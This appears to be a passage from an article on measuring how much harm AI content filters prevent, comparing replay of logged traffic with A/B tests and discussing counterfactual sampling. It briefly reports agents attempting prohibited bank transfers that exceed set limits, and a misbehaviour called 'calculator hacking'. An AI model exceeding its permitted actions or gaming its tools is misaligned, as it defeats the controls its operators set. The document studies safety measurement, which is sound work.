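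Counting blocked actions can mislead in the same way when the model is an agent. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave language models a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer, and ran the same tasks with and without the limit enforced. In tasks that required arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of runs when the software blocked such transfers, but completed one in only 41% of runs when the software allowed them. Blocking therefore prevented violations in at most 41% of runs, so the number of blocked attempts overstates its effect at least twofold.

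### The same 1,250 turns under every setting

Hu and colleagues, who work at Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, compared the same traffic with and without a filter, which an A/B test cannot do. Annotators wrote 1,250 English prompts about sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm, at severities from safe to high. The researchers sent 289 to GPT-4 and the other 961 to GPT-5.1, with external filtering disabled. Annotators labelled every prompt and response, and a text counted as harmful if they rated it medium or high in any category. The researchers then applied Microsoft's production filter to the inputs, the responses or both, using the same recorded turns each time.

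Without a filter, users would have seen 46 harmful responses. With a filter on responses, they would have seen 30, and the filter would have blocked 120 turns. So 16 of the 120 blocks, or 13%, prevented harm. The filter on inputs prevented harm more often, with 30 of its blocks, but it blocked 622 turns in total, so the share was 5%.

The researchers repeated the comparison on the 5,654 ToxicChat prompts, using a public filter. GPT-5 generated the responses, and language models graded them. Without a filter, 75 responses were harmful.

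| Data and filter position | Turns blocked | Harmful responses shown | Harms prevented | Share of blocks that were necessary | Range from A/B margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft, responses** | 120 | 30 | 16 | 13% | 16 to 46 |
| **Microsoft, inputs** | 622 | 16 | 30 | 5% | 30 to 46 |
| **Microsoft, both** | 651 | 12 | 34 | 5% | 34 to 46 |
| **ToxicChat, responses** | 230 | 35 | 40 | 17% | 40 to 75 |
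| **ToxicChat, inputs** | 726 | 16 | 59 | 8% | 59 to 75 |
| **ToxicChat, both** | 794 | 11 | 64 | 8% | 64 to 75 |

The last column shows the range of values that would be consistent with the two harm rates if they had come from separate arms. Replay gives the lowest value in each range, as it must when blocking an output cannot cause harm.

Replay is still more precise. With 1,250 turns in each of two arms, the difference between 46 and 30 would have a standard error of about 9, so the test could not rule out that the filter does nothing. When the same turns are run under both settings, the only chance error is in the count of 16, which has a standard error of 4. An A/B test would need nearly five times as many turns in each arm to be as precise.

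So few input blocks were necessary because the models answered most harmful prompts safely. Annotators considered 618 of the prompts harmful, and the models gave safe answers to 581 of those. Even an input filter that blocked exactly those 618 prompts would have prevented only 37 harmful responses, so 6% of its blocks would have been necessary. It would also have missed 9 harmful responses to harmless prompts. In one of these, GPT-4 responded to a plain sentence about the history of the thumbscrew by describing how the device crushes fingers.

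Comparing the settings on the same turns shows how much each filter adds to the other. Of the 46 harmful responses, either filter alone would have stopped 12, only the input filter would have stopped 18, only the response filter would have stopped 4, and neither would have stopped the remaining 12. A company that already filters responses would therefore prevent 18 more harmful responses by also filtering inputs, but it would block 531 more turns. A company that already filters inputs would prevent 4 more by also filtering responses, and would block 29 more turns.

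These results depend on how severe content must be to count as harmful. Hu and colleagues repeated the analysis with a lower and a higher threshold, applying each to both the filter and the human labels. With low-severity content included, their rates work out to 141 harmful responses, of which the response filter stopped 95, and 19% of its 512 blocks were necessary. At high severity, only 7 responses were harmful. The response filter blocked 22 turns but stopped none of the 7. Seven cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but a company that reported only the medium threshold would not see that its filter might be missing the worst outputs.

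When the system rewrote flagged responses instead of blocking them, users saw the same 30 harmful responses. The annotators found no harm in the rewrites, so rewriting prevented the same 16 harms and, by their labels, induced none. Those labels do not account for lost crisis information. An A/B test could not have ruled out induced harm for a filter that rewrites.

The ToxicChat results may make the filter look better than it is, because its developers had trained it on about half of the prompts. On those prompts, 25 of its 114 response blocks were necessary (22%), compared with 15 of 116 (13%) on the rest. This difference could be due to chance.

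### From a hostile benchmark to ordinary traffic

Half of the prompts in Microsoft's benchmark were harmful by design, so none of its rates describe ordinary use. The replay of 150,454 production inputs better reflects ordinary use, although it compared only two setups, both with the response filter on. Filtering inputs as well raised the number of blocked turns from about 172 to about 224 and cut the number of harmful responses shown by about two, so roughly 4% of the extra blocks were necessary. In the benchmark, 18 of the 531 extra blocks (3%) were necessary.

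With both filters on, 79% of blocked production turns began with a prompt that the grader rated harmless, compared with 10% in the benchmark. Almost all production requests are harmless, so even rare mistakes by the filter produce more blocks than real misuse does.

Both production figures depend on the unchecked grader, and an error of a few responses would change the 4% greatly. The researchers reported no production result with all filtering off, so the total number of harms prevented is unknown. The response filter cannot have prevented more than the 172 it blocked.

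### Users, environments and side effects

Recorded prompts stay the same whether or not the filter blocks a response, so replay misses both the retries that succeed after a block and the harms that follow when a mistaken block provokes a user. The counts above are all of responses, so we can learn little from them about θ for whole conversations.

Replay can also go wrong when the test environment differs from the live product. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments. They took the beginnings of real conversations, had a new model write the next response, and used the results to forecast how often it would misbehave after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast was for a behaviour they call calculator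 hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2.

The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay system, including its tools, and the live one. Without that mismatch, no forecast for the GPT-5.4 model would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The same problem would distort a comparison between a replay without the filter and live results with it. If the replay environment doubled the apparent harm rate from 400 to 800 per million while the live filtered rate stayed at 100, the lower bound on the preventable share would rise from 75% to 87.5%. A company should run the traffic with and without the filter in the same environment, and replay the live setting to check that it reproduces the live results.

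Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replaying a single response may miss how users and models adapt to each other over several turns. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. This is weak evidence about filters, because a block gives people much more reason to change their behaviour than an ordinary answer does.

Agents are harder to replay because they act on the world. The company can't rerun a real bank transfer or email with the filter off, so it needs a simulated environment. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose logging the random seed, the sampling settings, the model version and every tool's reply, then replaying the agent against those stored replies. This works until the agent does something it did not do originally. For example, if removing the filter leads it to query a different database, the log contains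 no reply.

Even a perfect copy of the files may not reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, then continued each one with a fixed script instead of a model. At a tool failure rate of 5%, the restored copies diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states, and at a rate of 20%, they diverged in 20 of the 24. The saved files were identical to the originals but did not record the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that position removed every divergence.

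Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, even when all five differed from the original run. Replays can therefore be consistent but inaccurate, so the company has to compare them with the original run. The differences never changed the final grade in this experiment, so a company that counts only harmful outcomes might be unaffected by them, or might fail to notice them.

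### When the model has to answer again

A logged draft also avoids a problem that arises when running with and without the filter requires separate answers, which can differ by chance alone. Separate answers are needed when a filter rewrites the user's prompt, asks for a second draft or sends the request to another model.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. Four small open models each answered 876 harmful prompts with five random seeds at each of several *temperatures*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. At a temperature of 1.0, the verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) changed between seeds for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. At zero, where the model should always pick the most likely word, it still changed for 5% to 12%, partly because of hardware rounding and partly because the grader was inconsistent.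 Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category.

Suppose a request has a 50% chance of a harmful answer with the filter and a 50% chance without it. The share of prevented harm then depends on how the company matches the random draws in the two settings:

| Random draws | Harmful either way | Prevented harm | Induced harm | Harmless either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same luck in both** | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
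| **Independent** | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| **Opposite luck** | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Every row has the same harm rates and a net reduction of zero. More replays would not help determine which row is right, because whoever designs the replay chooses the row.

One option is to use the same random numbers to generate the answers with and without the filter. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of one), and a sampler uses random numbers to pick one. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) compares models that share these random numbers. Sharing them changes which answers are paired together, but not how often each model gives any particular answer. When the models tend to succeed or fail together, the measured difference between them is less noisy. In some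 of the paper's tests, 75% fewer samples were enough to reach the same conclusion. A company could use this method to measure the net reduction in harmful outputs with fewer samples.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses shared random numbers to work out what a model would have written after a different prompt. Its sampler adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the model chose token A over token B when their probabilities were 60% and 40%, and a changed prompt makes them 70% and 30%. With the same random numbers, the sampler is certain to choose A again, whereas a fresh draw would choose B 30% of the time. This property is called *counterfactual stability*. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer suitable random numbers from text the model has already written.

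Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects that this treats a random process as if hidden facts determined it. If we assume such facts exist but don't know them, the observed probabilities don't constrain the counterfactual answer at all. If we use the actual random numbers, the answer can depend on trivia such as the day, since a sampler that takes its seed from the clock might have produced a harmful answer on Tuesday and a safe one on Wednesday. Beckers proposes treating the randomness as real, so that the model's answer to a different prompt is a fresh draw. This gives the independent row of the table and requires no access to the sampler.

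Beckers also shows how much counterfactual stability assumes beyond the data. If a model picks uniformly among 1,000 answers after either of two prompts, stability implies that it would certainly have given the same answer to the other prompt, although nothing in the probabilities supports this. Beckers accepts the property as a useful bias for some purposes but not as a general account of what would have happened.

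Fresh draws can credit a filter with preventing harm when all it does is resample the output. Suppose a filter adds an irrelevant sentence to every prompt and leaves the risk of harm at 50%. With fresh draws, it counts as preventing harm in a quarter of cases and inducing it in another quarter. The safest figure to report is the net reduction, which is the same however the draws are matched, along with a range for θ.

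Repeated replay can narrow that range for each prompt. If many replays show that a request leads to harm 80% of the time without the filter and 30% of the time with it, the simple bounds on the chance of a prevented harm are 50% and 70%. The chance would be 56% if the outcomes with and without the filter were independent draws. In effect, the prompt becomes a covariate, and the company no longer needs similar conversations to estimate the prompt's harm rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) applies much the same idea to agents. It resamples one step of a run, lets the agent continue, and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

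None of this matters for a hard block on a single response, since the user receives a harmless notice whatever the model would have written. It also doesn't matter before the filter has intervened. Under Beckers' rules, a step whose inputs stay the same keeps its actual result, so the company should reuse the recorded draft instead of generating a new one. If it regenerated both answers independently, a filter that never intervened in a conversation could appear to both prevent and induce harm.

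### Replay for the draft, an A/B test for the conversation

Replay and A/B tests have different weaknesses, so a company can use each to make up for the other's. If a filter leaves unflagged conversations alone, a conversation runs the same way with the filter on or off until the first flag. If the draft at that flag is harmful, the conversation would have been harmful without the filter, whatever the user did next. The company can see how the conversation actually ended in the filter-on arm, so it knows both outcomes.

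Only conversations whose first flag was on a harmless draft remain uncertain, because nobody knows how they would have continued without the interruption. The company can find conversations of the same kind in the filter-off arm by running the filter there in shadow deployment. It can use the type of first flag as a covariate because that type is fixed before the filter acts.

In the running example, now with conversations of any length, the result per million might look like this:

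| First flag | Conversations | Harmful, filter off | Harmful, filter on | Prevented harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 998,000 | 85 | 85 | 0 |
| **On a harmful draft** | 300 | 300 | 10 | 290 |
| **On a harmless draft** | 1,700 | 15 | 5 | 10 to 15 |
| **Total** | 1,000,000 | 400 | 100 | 300 to 305 |

In the second row, 10 users got a harmful answer later despite the first block, which replaying single responses would have missed. In the third, the A/B test supplies the harm rates used in the simple bounds. The interval is 5 wide, compared with 15 using the log of flags alone and 100 using only the harm rates.

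The work is manageable because reviewers read one draft for each of the 2,000 flagged conversations per million, and the company labels final outcomes as it would in any A/B test. If blocked users often start new conversations, the company should assign each user, rather than each conversation, to an arm and look for each user's first flag during the test.

For the most dangerous kinds of output, the company may be unwilling to turn the filter off for anyone. Without a filter-off arm, it cannot complete the third row, but the second row needs only filtered traffic. That row is enough to show that the filter prevented at least 290 harmful conversations per million, or about 262 after allowing for sampling error.
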